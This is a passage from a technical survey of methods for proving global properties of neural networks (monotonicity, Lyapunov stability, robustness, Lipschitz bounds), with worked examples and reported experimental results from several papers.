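They argue that thousands of steps with new points cover the domain well. That is doubtful even for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records with 13 inputs. A cube that spans a quarter of each input's range fills only 0.25¹³ of the domain, or about 1.5 parts in 100 million. Ten thousand steps would draw about 10 million points, and there is an 86% chance that they would all miss a given cube of this size. Coverage is even harder for another of their datasets, which has 276 inputs. Sampling can still work, because changing the weights to correct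 the slope at one point also changes slopes elsewhere, but only the verifier provides a guarantee.

Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS data with a monotonicity penalty, but it still violated monotonicity in a way that could go unnoticed. Around one person's record, the predicted risk rose as it should with each of the four monotonic inputs when the others stayed fixed. Yet lowering several of these inputs together also increased the predicted risk.

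The networks that passed verification were competitive. On COMPAS they reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for Deep Lattice Networks, an architecture that is monotonic by construction, and 68.5% for monotonic decision trees. On a dataset of loan defaults, they reached 65.2%, compared with 65.1% for Deep Lattice Networks. Because all the models compared were monotonic, these results don't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

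### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Random sampling spends most of its points where the network already behaves correctly. Counterexample-guided training searches for violations and learns from those. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use the following loop:

1. Train a network on the current data.
2. Ask a solver for inputs in the region that violate the property. If none exist, stop.
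3. Replace the output at each counterexample with the nearest output that satisfies the property.
4. Add the corrected pairs to the data, along with nearby samples that satisfy the property, and return to step 1.

Their worked example has one input:

N(x) = −ReLU(2x + 8) + 5·ReLU(−3x − 7) + 2

The property requires that the output not be positive when x ≤ 0. At x = −3, both ReLU terms equal 2, so N(−3) = −2 + 10 + 2 = 10, which violates the property. The nearest permitted output is 0, so the loop adds the pair (−3, 0) to the training data.

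Zavatteri and colleagues applied the method to a household robot. Its network receives 28 inputs that describe a room and the people in it, and rates how appropriate each of eight actions would be. One property requires the network to rate mopping the floor no higher than any other action when a child is within 0.6 metres. The loop succeeded for all 15 combinations of network shape and learning rate, taking 16 to 65 rounds and between 14 minutes and two and a half hours. The average squared error on test data hardly changed. It was 0.059–0.066 before the loop and 0.061–0.067 after.

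The small change in test error mostly reflects behaviour outside the region where a child is that close, because only 2% of the data falls inside it. Three quarters of the data points in the region violate the property, so the human ratings behind the data often conflict with it. The data also follows another condition that links two inputs, since the distance to the nearest child is set to its maximum when no child is present. The box does not enforce this condition, so the region includes impossible scenes with "no children" and "a child within 0.6 metres".

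A second property requires that mopping near a person never score higher than mopping near an animal, whatever else differs between the two scenes. Some networks satisfied it after two rounds, but others needed up to 136 rounds and 14 hours. In the worst case, the error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. If two scenes each have both a person and an animal nearby, the property applies in both directions, so neither can score higher than the other. All such scenes must therefore have the same mopping score, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

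Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could run forever, but use learning theory to argue that it stops with high probability. The argument seems incomplete, because this kind of theory limits only how often violations occur, while the loop runs until there are none.

### When the search finds nothing

When the solver in this loop reports that no counterexample exists, it has ruled out every input in the region, so the result is a proof. Many training methods for controllers replace the solver with PGD, which is much faster. But PGD tests only finitely many inputs and can miss a violation in a box just as it can in a ball, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

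In a box with six inputs, a violating region that spans 5% of each input's range fills 0.05⁶ of the volume, or about 1.6 parts in 100 million. If a million starting points are chosen at random, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one lands inside the region. PGD would find the region more often if the slope around it pointed inwards, but nothing guarantees this.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that small counterexamples can remain after counterexample-guided training. Its verification procedure therefore searches again inside small parts of the region, where an attack is more likely to succeed, and shrinks the region to exclude any violations it finds. The final guarantee is sound, but the region it covers depends partly on the trained network.

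### Bounds for a whole box

Certified training uses a certified upper bound, which is a number U such that the violation V(x) is at most U for every input x in the box. If U is at most 0, the property holds throughout the box. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst violation, so it can't establish this.

The simplest method passes an interval through the network. For the function from the first section, f(x) = 5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6), with x between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second subtracts between 0 and 2. The method therefore bounds f between −2 and 3, while its true range is 0 to 1. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x.

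Linear bounds keep track of x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. For the first unit, the upper line is 0.6x. With α = 0.6 for the second unit, this gives

f(x) ≤ 5 · 0.6x − 5 · 0.6(x − 0.6) = 1.8

The x cancels out. A similar calculation with α = 0.4 for the first unit gives f(x) ≥ −0.8. Splitting the interval in the middle improves the bounds further:

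| Region | True range | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 3 | −0.8 to 1.8 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 |

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.2. The linear bound for the whole interval, 1.8, is too loose to prove this, but the bounds for the two halves, 0.5 and 1, are tight enough. Splitting helps because a unit that is always on or always off within a smaller region needs no approximation there. In the right half, for instance, the first unit is always on.

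On a large region, most units can be either on or off, and each of them adds some error that accumulates from layer to layer. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains. Certified training had therefore mostly dealt with small balls around data points, where a single bound per ball can be tight enough to be useful.

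### Splitting hard boxes during training

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends certified training to a whole region by using boxes of inputs as training data. Its method, CT-BaB, trains controllers meant to return a physical system to a resting state, such as hovering in place for a drone.

To prove that a controller does this, they train a second function E alongside it, called a Lyapunov function, which acts like a measure of energy. E is 0 at the resting state and positive everywhere else by construction. With x⁺ for the state one time step after x, B for the box of states under study, and constants ρ > 0 and κ between 0 and 1, the requirement is

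∀x ∈ B: E(x) < ρ ⟹ E(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)E(x) and x⁺ ∈ B

If the system starts in B with energy below ρ, the next state is also in B and has less energy, so the requirement also applies at every later step. After t steps, the energy is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, and the system approaches the resting state. The states in B with E(x) < ρ form the region of attraction, the set of starting states for which the proof guarantees a return to rest.

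Because E has trainable parameters, training can satisfy this implication by making E at least ρ almost everywhere, so that the premise is rarely true. The region of attraction is then tiny. Shi and colleagues therefore add a loss that lowers E at random points whenever too few of them have E below ρ.

The training works as follows:

1. Divide B into a grid of boxes, roughly as many as fit into one training batch of 30,000.
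2. Compute a certified upper bound on the violation in each box. Gradient descent can lower this bound because it is a differentiable function of the weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the positive bounds, along with a small penalty for violations that PGD finds.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box whose bound is still positive in half. Choose the input whose division gives the lowest total loss.
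5. Continue with the new set of boxes, which still covers all of B.

The method splits a box only when the bound fails on it, whereas a uniform fine grid would waste most of its boxes on easy parts of B. Every training step changes the weights, so a box that has passed can fail later, and the method then splits it further.

After training, Shi and colleagues fix the weights and run α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with further splitting. They need this step because up to 6% of the boxes still had a positive bound when training stopped. The verifier can start from the boxes that training produced instead of dividing B from scratch. If verification fails, training can continue, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed eventually.

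### What it achieved on a quadrotor

The hardest tests used a simplified quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. With state feedback, the controller receives the drone's exact state, six numbers for its position, tilt and velocities. With output feedback, it receives four distance readings and must estimate the state. That version reduces the state to four numbers but adds four estimation errors, making eight in total. The earlier method in the table used counterexample-guided training with PGD.

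| | State feedback, earlier method | State feedback, CT-BaB | Output feedback, earlier method | Output feedback, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Training time | 8.1 minutes | 1.5 hours | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Verification time | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Total time | 1.24 hours | 1.51 hours | 9.02 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Volume of the proved region | 3.29 | 54.39 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

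The proved region grew 16-fold with state feedback and 164-fold with output feedback. Verification became about 80 times faster with state feedback and 11 times faster with output feedback, but much of that gain comes from reusing the training boxes. Without this reuse, verification took 144 seconds for the state-feedback controller and had not finished after 12 hours for the output-feedback controller. CT-BaB also moves work from verification into training, and with state feedback the total time was longer than before.

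The increase in volume exaggerates how much the regions grew in each direction. If a region in eight dimensions grows equally in every direction, multiplying its volume by 164 takes a factor of only about 1.9 in each. For the six-dimensional system, the corresponding factor is 1.6. The proved regions are still small parts of B, about 1% with state feedback and 0.1% with output feedback. In the rest of B, the requirement holds only because its premise is false. The regions' small size is partly unavoidable, because E is quadratic for these systems and its region of attraction is an ellipsoid wherever B doesn't cut it off. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

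### Why the method suits few inputs

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of sample points needed to cover a domain. Halving each input's range once produces 64 boxes for six inputs, 256 for eight and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Adaptive splitting lowers the count but doesn't remove the problem. For the state-feedback quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during training, and the final verification required checking another 154 million regions. With output feedback, verification required checking 2.7 billion.

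Splitting six inputs evenly into 29 million boxes divides each input's range into about 17 intervals. On an MNIST image, the same number of boxes would be enough to halve the ranges of 24 pixels once, leaving the other 760 with their full range, so the bounds would remain almost as loose as before. The networks in these experiments were also tiny, with eight units in each hidden layer of the controller.

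Shi and colleagues describe the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation they share with earlier work. They suggest splitting on the network's internal units as well as its inputs during training. Verifiers can already split on internal units after training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that verifiers do this by considering separately the cases in which an undecided ReLU unit is on and off. With k undecided units, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases.

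## Proving that a trained network has a global property

A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. For local robustness, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes three possible answers: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result.

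A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a property that does not hold. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Boetius and Leue define the terms slightly differently. They call a verifier sound if it reports a proof exactly when the property holds, and complete if it terminates.

The linear bounds in the previous section are sound but incomplete. They gave an upper limit of 1.8 for a function that never exceeds 1, so they could not prove that it stays below 1.2. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers take exponential time on deep networks and incomplete ones lose too much precision, even in a single ε-ball.

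Soundness usually refers to a theoretical network that computes with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes this network from the deployed one, which rounds its intermediate results. A proof about the theoretical network doesn't automatically hold for the deployed one.

### Why exact answers can take so long

"Reluplex" (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a box of inputs is NP-complete. If every unit is fixed as on or off, linear programming can quickly check for a counterexample, but the number of on-off patterns can double with each added unit. No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

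The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution has to make all of them true. Represent true as 1 and false as 0. The clause then becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 0 if c is true and a and b are false, and 1 for every other combination. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network subtracts a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a. This term is 0 at both ends of the interval and positive in between. The sum of all these terms reaches m only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A fast way to decide whether the output always stays below m would therefore be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

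Incomplete verifiers avoid the exponential search, but their bounds are looser on larger regions. If the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between −r and r, the upper line from the previous section is r/2 above the true value at z = 0, so doubling the range doubles this error. Larger regions also leave more units undecided. Fukuda and colleagues counted the undecided units in two copies of an MNIST network, with 2,068 units in total, while varying how many pixels could change. On average, 17 were undecided when an eighth of the pixels could change, 83 when half could and 406 when all could.

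### One network that runs several copies

Most verifiers accept a box of inputs and a condition on the output of one run. Pairwise properties need two runs, so Boetius and Leue build a larger network in which a single run includes both. It has three parts:

1. A small network, In, turns a point w from a box W into the inputs to compare, x and x′.
2. Two identical copies of the tested network f compute f(x) and f(x′).
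3. Another small network, Sat, combines the inputs and outputs into one number, which is non-negative exactly when this pair satisfies the property.

The tested network has the global property if and only if

∀w ∈ W: Sat(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)) ≥ 0, where (x, x′) = In(w)

The two small networks have fixed weights that express the requirement exactly, so they need no training. The verifier must support networks whose parts branch and rejoin, as α,β-CROWN does. Properties that compare more inputs need more copies of the trained network.

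For monotonicity in input i, the first part has to produce every pair with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ. These pairs of values form a triangle, which a box cannot describe. Boetius and Leue therefore let two numbers a and b range freely over the limits of input i and sort them:

xᵢ = min(a, b) and x′ᵢ = max(a, b)

ReLU units can do the sorting exactly, because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

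Every ordered pair appears, since a and b may already be in order. For an output that must never fall, the last part is

Sat = f(x′) − f(x)

Boetius and Leue consider an output that must never increase, so they subtract in the opposite order. Their printed construction also chooses all the other coordinates of x and x′ separately, which repeats the omission in their formula for monotonicity. Using one shared value for each of the other inputs fixes this and reduces the box W from 2n dimensions to n + 1 for a network with n inputs.

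The non-monotonic function from the first section drops from 0 at x = 0.4 to −0.5 at x = 0.5. The point w = (0.5, 0.4) has the larger input first, so sorting it gives x = 0.4 and x′ = 0.5. Sat is then −0.5 − 0 = −0.5. The negative value means that the function violates monotonicity at the two inputs in w.

For a Lipschitz bound K, every pair of inputs is relevant, so W is simply two copies of the domain and In leaves its input unchanged. The last part is

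Sat = K · max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| − max |fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)|

with the first maximum over the inputs and the second over the outputs. ReLU units can compute this too, because |t| = max(t, −t). The first section's other function, which climbs from 0 to 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, fails for K = 3: the pair 0.4 and 0.6 gives 3 · 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. With K = 5, Sat never falls below 0.

In both constructions, Sat is exactly 0 for every network when the two inputs coincide, so a bound that is even slightly too low cannot prove the property there. Cutting the box into smaller pieces shrinks the error but may never remove it, so the verifier also has to split on the units. The monotonicity check by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by bounding the slope of one copy of the network.

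Another property limits how much a network's scores can change between any two inputs within δ of each other. In takes an input x and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −δ and δ. It returns x and x + τ, with any coordinate outside the domain reset to the nearest limit. Sat is the permitted change minus the largest actual change in any score. Boetius and Leue did not run a verifier on any of these constructions, so their work shows that existing tools can express global properties but not how long a proof takes.

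### What separate bounds lose

The second copy doubles the number of units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and two copies have up to 2⁶⁰⁰. Approximation avoids searching through these patterns, but it can lose the information that the two inputs are close.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

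h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)

output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Suppose a verifier bounds each copy separately. In both copies, h₁, h₂ and the output lie between 0 and 1.5. These bounds allow the two outputs to differ by up to 1.5, which is 7.5 times the true maximum. Reducing the permitted input change to 0.001 would not lower this figure, because the bounds don't depend on the size of the change.

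Wang and colleagues add a variable for the difference between the copies at every unit and bound the differences layer by layer:

- The weighted sum inside each hidden unit changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.
- A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₁ and h₂ also change by at most 0.15.
- The difference h₁ − h₂, and therefore the output, changes by at most 0.3.

The remaining error comes from treating the changes in h₁ and h₂ as independent. h₁ rises most when both inputs rise, but h₂ falls most when x₁ rises and x₂ falls. Linear bounds on the differences partly account for this dependence. If the sum inside a unit changes by Δz, between −0.15 and 0.15, the unit's output changes by between 0.5Δz − 0.075 and 0.5Δz + 0.075. Together, these bounds limit the change in h₁ − h₂ to 0.25. Wang and colleagues then relax the last ReLU in the same way and report a bound of 0.275, although 0.25 was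 already a valid bound on the change in the output.

They tested the method on small networks that predict fuel consumption. For a network with 16 hidden units, Reluplex took eight hours to find the exact maximum change, while their method bounded it in one second. Neither Reluplex nor an exact integer-programming method finished within 24 hours on a network with 64 hidden units. Where exact values were available, their method's bounds were 13% to 40% too high.

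On an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden units, the method took 3.5 hours to prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 can change one output score by at most 1.521. PGD around the dataset images found a change of 0.519. The true maximum lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of almost three.

Wang and colleagues also used the method on a simulated car that estimates its distance from the car ahead with a camera. They proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. They then added 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error, and the total of 0.1298 is below the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate. The proof covers every image in the chosen pixel box, but 0.0730 is only the largest error on the dataset, so the safety argument assumes that no new image produces a larger error.

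### Giving the copies shared terms

Athavale and colleagues keep the link by writing both inputs in terms of shared quantities. For an input between 0 and 1 and a permitted difference of 0.1, they use

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ each range from −1 to 1. The shared e₁ moves both inputs across the domain together, and the other two move them apart. Subtracting gives x − x′ = 0.05(e₂ − e₃), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. They prove that this form covers exactly the pairs they want.

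Simpler forms for x and x′ don't work. If x and x′ use the same terms, they are always equal, so the verifier misses every pair of distinct inputs. If they share no terms, they can differ by as much as 1. Defining x′ as x plus an independent shift of up to 0.1 in either direction keeps them close but lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report counterexamples outside the domain.

TwoSafe propagates bounds on the difference between the two copies of the network, along with bounds for each copy. Approximating the copies separately can give loose bounds on this difference, even when the inputs are identical. In one example, an undecided ReLU adds a separate error term in each copy, so the bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 1. Tracking the difference gives the correct answer, 0.

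TwoSafe handled networks with six layers of 50 units, as well as the 500-unit activity-recognition network described above. Athavale and colleagues' earlier method, which used exact solving, had handled networks of up to 15 units.

### Finding the smallest safe confidence

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, computes the smallest confidence τ above which a chosen kind of change to an input can never alter its label, instead of checking a given τ. Because a requirement on all inputs is hard for solvers to handle, VHAGaR looks for the highest confidence at which some input still has a counterexample. Each counterexample raises the lower limit on τ, and the solver lowers the upper limit by ruling out counterexamples at higher confidences. If the solver stops early, τ still lies between the two limits.

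The solver represents each ReLU in each copy with a variable that is 0 or 1. VHAGaR shortens the search in two ways. It looks for relations between the copies. If the change blackens one pixel, for example, every first-layer unit that doesn't receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one variable can replace two. It also uses an attack to search for a counterexample at high confidence. The attack starts from many inputs that the network classifies with different levels of confidence, and adjusts both the inputs and the changes to them.

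The networks had between 20 and 2,077 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. The table gives some of the MNIST results as percentages of the highest confidence that any input in the pixel box can produce. Each result is an average over pairs of an original label and a wrong label. Marabou ran for the full three hours in every row.

| Network and change | VHAGaR's limits on τ | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's limits | Highest confidence on a dataset image |
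|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, 0.05 per pixel | 57–58% | 3.9 minutes | 30–157% | 73% |
| 100 units, 0.1 per pixel | 80–81% | 0.4 minutes | 54–154% | 73% |
| 550 units, 0.05 per pixel | 23–44% | 180 minutes | 3–181% | 30% |
| 2,077 units, 0.05 per pixel | 25% | 4.9 minutes | 0–304% | 42% |
| 2,077 units, rotation by 10° | 79% | 1.6 minutes | 0–595% | 42% |

The number of units doesn't determine the running time. At 0.05 per pixel, VHAGaR finished in five minutes on the largest network but ran out of time on one with about a quarter as many units.

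Over all the experiments, the average gap between the limits was 1.9 percentage points for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. The difference in the gaps is somewhat inflated, because no input exceeds 100% and a limit of 304% therefore proves no more than one just above 100%.

An exact threshold can still be too high to be useful for real images. The largest network is safe against a 10° rotation only above 79% of the maximum confidence, but the highest confidence it reaches on a dataset image averages 42%. The guarantee therefore applies mainly to inputs unlike any in the dataset. For a perturbation of 0.05 per pixel, the threshold is 25%, which is low enough to cover some real images.

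Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also made an estimate from data alone, by searching 70,000 dataset images for the highest confidence at which a counterexample existed. For the largest network at 0.05 per pixel, the estimate was 12%, about half the true value. VHAGaR's lower limits were on average 9.2 times as high as those from the dataset. Local checks at known images can therefore badly underestimate the worst case over the domain, although some of the inputs that produce that worst case may be noise.

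### Splitting on the difference between copies

Branch and bound normally splits on whether a unit is on or off. Fukuda and colleagues split on whether the sum inside a unit is larger in the first copy or in the second. If the sum is larger in the first copy by Δz, the unit's output in the first copy minus its output in the second is between 0 and Δz. This excludes many combinations that the original linear bounds allowed. In a tiny example, splitting on whether one unit was on or off limited the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting on the difference at the same unit raised the lower limit to −0.067.

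The SABRE verifier estimates which difference would tighten the final bound most and splits on that one first. It remains incomplete because, even after it has split on every difference, the change in a unit's output can lie anywhere between 0 and Δz.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They first ran RaVeN, an approximation method that does not use splitting, and then tried different ways of settling the remaining problems.

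| Benchmark | Units | Problems | Settled by RaVeN | Added by splitting on units | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 problems, or 39%. On CIFAR-10, splitting on units worked better overall because it did better on problems with the smallest permitted input difference, 1/256, where it settled 16 and SABRE settled 5. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and splitting on units settled 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that when the inputs differ only slightly, the relational bounds have little error for SABRE to remove.

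The image results are proofs of pairwise properties over local regions, not over the whole domain. Both inputs vary freely within a small cube around a given image. On MNIST, the cube spans at most 9.4% of each pixel's range. The 9,518 units are therefore not comparable with the 2,077 units for which VHAGaR covered every possible image.

Athavale and colleagues write that local verifiers scale to thousands of units, while global ones scale to tens at most. The global limit is true of their own earlier method but not of the whole field, since Wang and colleagues had already computed bounds, though loose ones, on score changes for a network with 5,824 units. A local proof is still much easier for a network of the same size because it involves only one copy of the network and a small region in which most units are always on or always off.

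### Certificates that allow a small probability of failure

Sampling can handle larger networks if a guarantee about most inputs is enough. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe realistic inputs with a probabilistic program, a set of linked random choices that produces a new example of a given class each time it runs. They then estimate the robustness risk R, the probability that a generated input has a violation within a given distance. Their certificate has the form

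P( |estimate − R| < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the permitted error in the estimate. With independent samples and a reliable check of each one, about 18,400 samples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, whatever the size of the network.

Checking each sample is the difficult part, because deciding whether any violation exists nearby is the local verification problem again. Li and colleagues therefore relax the check by accepting an input if at most a chosen fraction t of its random neighbours violate the property, and they plot how many inputs pass as t varies.

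One way to estimate very small shares of violating neighbours is to assume that the best rival label's lead over the reference label is roughly normally distributed among the neighbours. If the average lead is four standard deviations below 0, about 3 neighbours in 100,000 violate the property. A second method, which moves step by step towards rarer events, corrects these estimates but needs more computation. An input with 3 violations per 100,000 neighbours passes at the threshold t = 0.0001, but an attacker who can search the neighbourhood needs to find only one of them.

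## Networks built to have a bounded Lipschitz constant

Engineers can restrict the form of a network so that its slope stays below a known limit over the whole input domain, whatever values training gives the weights. A verifier then doesn't have to work out how steep the finished network is. Most research on such networks uses Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates) rather than the largest change in any one coordinate.

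### Multiplying the layers' constants

Suppose a network applies a function g with Lipschitz constant a, then a function h with constant b. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ b‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ab‖x − x′‖

so ab is a valid bound for the two together. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove this rule along with similar ones for sums and concatenations. Applied layer by layer, it shows that the product of the layers' constants bounds the whole network.

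The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is easy to find. For a ReLU it is 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, it is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard to compute, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*, so the product of the layers' constants serves as a substitute that is easier to compute.

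The product of the layers' spectral norms can also be a very loose bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. The spectral norms are 2 and 3, so the bound is 6. Together, the layers multiply the coordinates by 0.2 and 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3. The bound is 20 times too high because the two layers stretch different coordinates. With ten such pairs in a row, the bound is about 60 million and the true constant is about 0.000006.

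The bound is exact if every layer stretches all directions equally. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. Such a matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1.

### Holding each layer at 1

The simplest way to limit a layer's constant to 1 is to divide its matrix by the matrix's spectral norm. In the example, this gives diag(1, 0.05) and diag(0.033, 1). The bound of 1 is now valid, but the true constant of the pair is only 0.05. The network is therefore much flatter than it needs to be, which makes it hard to separate the scores of different labels. Many recent designs use orthogonal matrices for this reason.

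One way to get orthogonal weight matrices is to add a penalty on WᵀW − I to the loss. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, explains that in practice this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so the bound on the Lipschitz constant is no longer strict.

Orthogonal parametrisation makes the limit exact. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses

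W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where A = θ − θᵀ

Because Aᵀ = −A, the matrix W = exp(A) satisfies WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. With two coordinates, A contains a single free number t, and W is a rotation by the angle t. The Cayley transform uses a matrix inverse instead of the exponential series, but it cannot produce some orthogonal matrices, such as the half-turn in two dimensions. Ordinary gradient descent works with either map, but each training step has to compute the map and its gradient for every layer.

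In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) start with orthogonal matrices and make only updates that preserve orthogonality. Each step replaces W with W·exp(A), where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient, with Aᵀ = −A. When A is small enough, they approximate exp(A) by I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, with A at the cut-off size for this approximation, the omitted terms lengthen a vector by about 2 parts in 10 million per step. These errors add up, so after each pass through the data they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

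Preserving distances is harder in image networks, because most of them use convolutions, which compute each pixel from a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that when the pattern of weights is small compared with the image, a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may also flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions, and instead shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

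### Why the activation matters

A ReLU never enlarges a distance, but it can shrink one, because it turns all negative numbers into 0. The function |x| shows the effect. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer turns x into (x, −x) and the last adds the two results. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2. If we divide both layers' weights by √2 to bring the bound down to 1, the network outputs only |x|/2.

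An activation that sorts pairs of numbers avoids this loss. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns exactly |x|. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it keeps the length of the vector. LipNeXt uses a related activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

Networks with sorting activations can approximate every single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the largest coordinate change as its measure of distance, and that the question remains open for functions with several outputs. ReLU networks can also approximate these single-output functions if their layers add their input to their output.

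The attention layers of language models don't fit this scheme. They multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. Their Lipschitz constant is finite on a bounded domain, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built from these layers) with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

### From a slope bound to a radius

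Suppose the score vector f has Lipschitz constant at most L, and y is the label with the highest score at x. The margin is the lead of y over its closest rival:

M(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all labels j ≠ y

If the input moves by a distance r, the scores change by some vector v of length at most Lr. The lead of y over j changes by v_y − v_j, which is at most √2 times the length of v. Label j therefore cannot overtake y while √2·Lr is less than M(x), so the label stays the same within the radius

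M(x) / (L√2)

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score by 0.7 and raises the other by 0.7, and the vector (−0.7, 0.7) has length 0.99. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network. Multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the radius doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, unlike the confidence thresholds discussed earlier.

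The slope bound holds on every input, but the guaranteed radius has to be computed separately for each one. The radius shrinks to 0 at the decision boundary, so in a network with L = 1 it may be 0.99 around one picture and 0.01 around another.

The radius also doesn't depend on whether the predicted label is right, so a confident mistake gets as large a radius as an equally confident correct answer. If the picture shows a coat and the score of 3.0 belongs to "shirt", the certificate guarantees that the network will call every picture within 0.99 a shirt. Certified robust accuracy leaves out such cases by using the known labels of the test images, but new images don't come with labels.

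### Training with an output that abstains

Leino and colleagues build the certificate into the network. Their GloRo networks use slope bounds to compute a score for the abstaining output ⊥ described earlier. Let Kᵢ be a bound on the slope of score i, and j the label with the highest score. The score of ⊥ is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [ fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ]

Within a distance ε, score j can fall by at most Kⱼε and score i can rise by at most Kᵢε. If fⱼ(x) is higher than f_⊥(x), no other label can score higher than j within that distance, and the network returns j.

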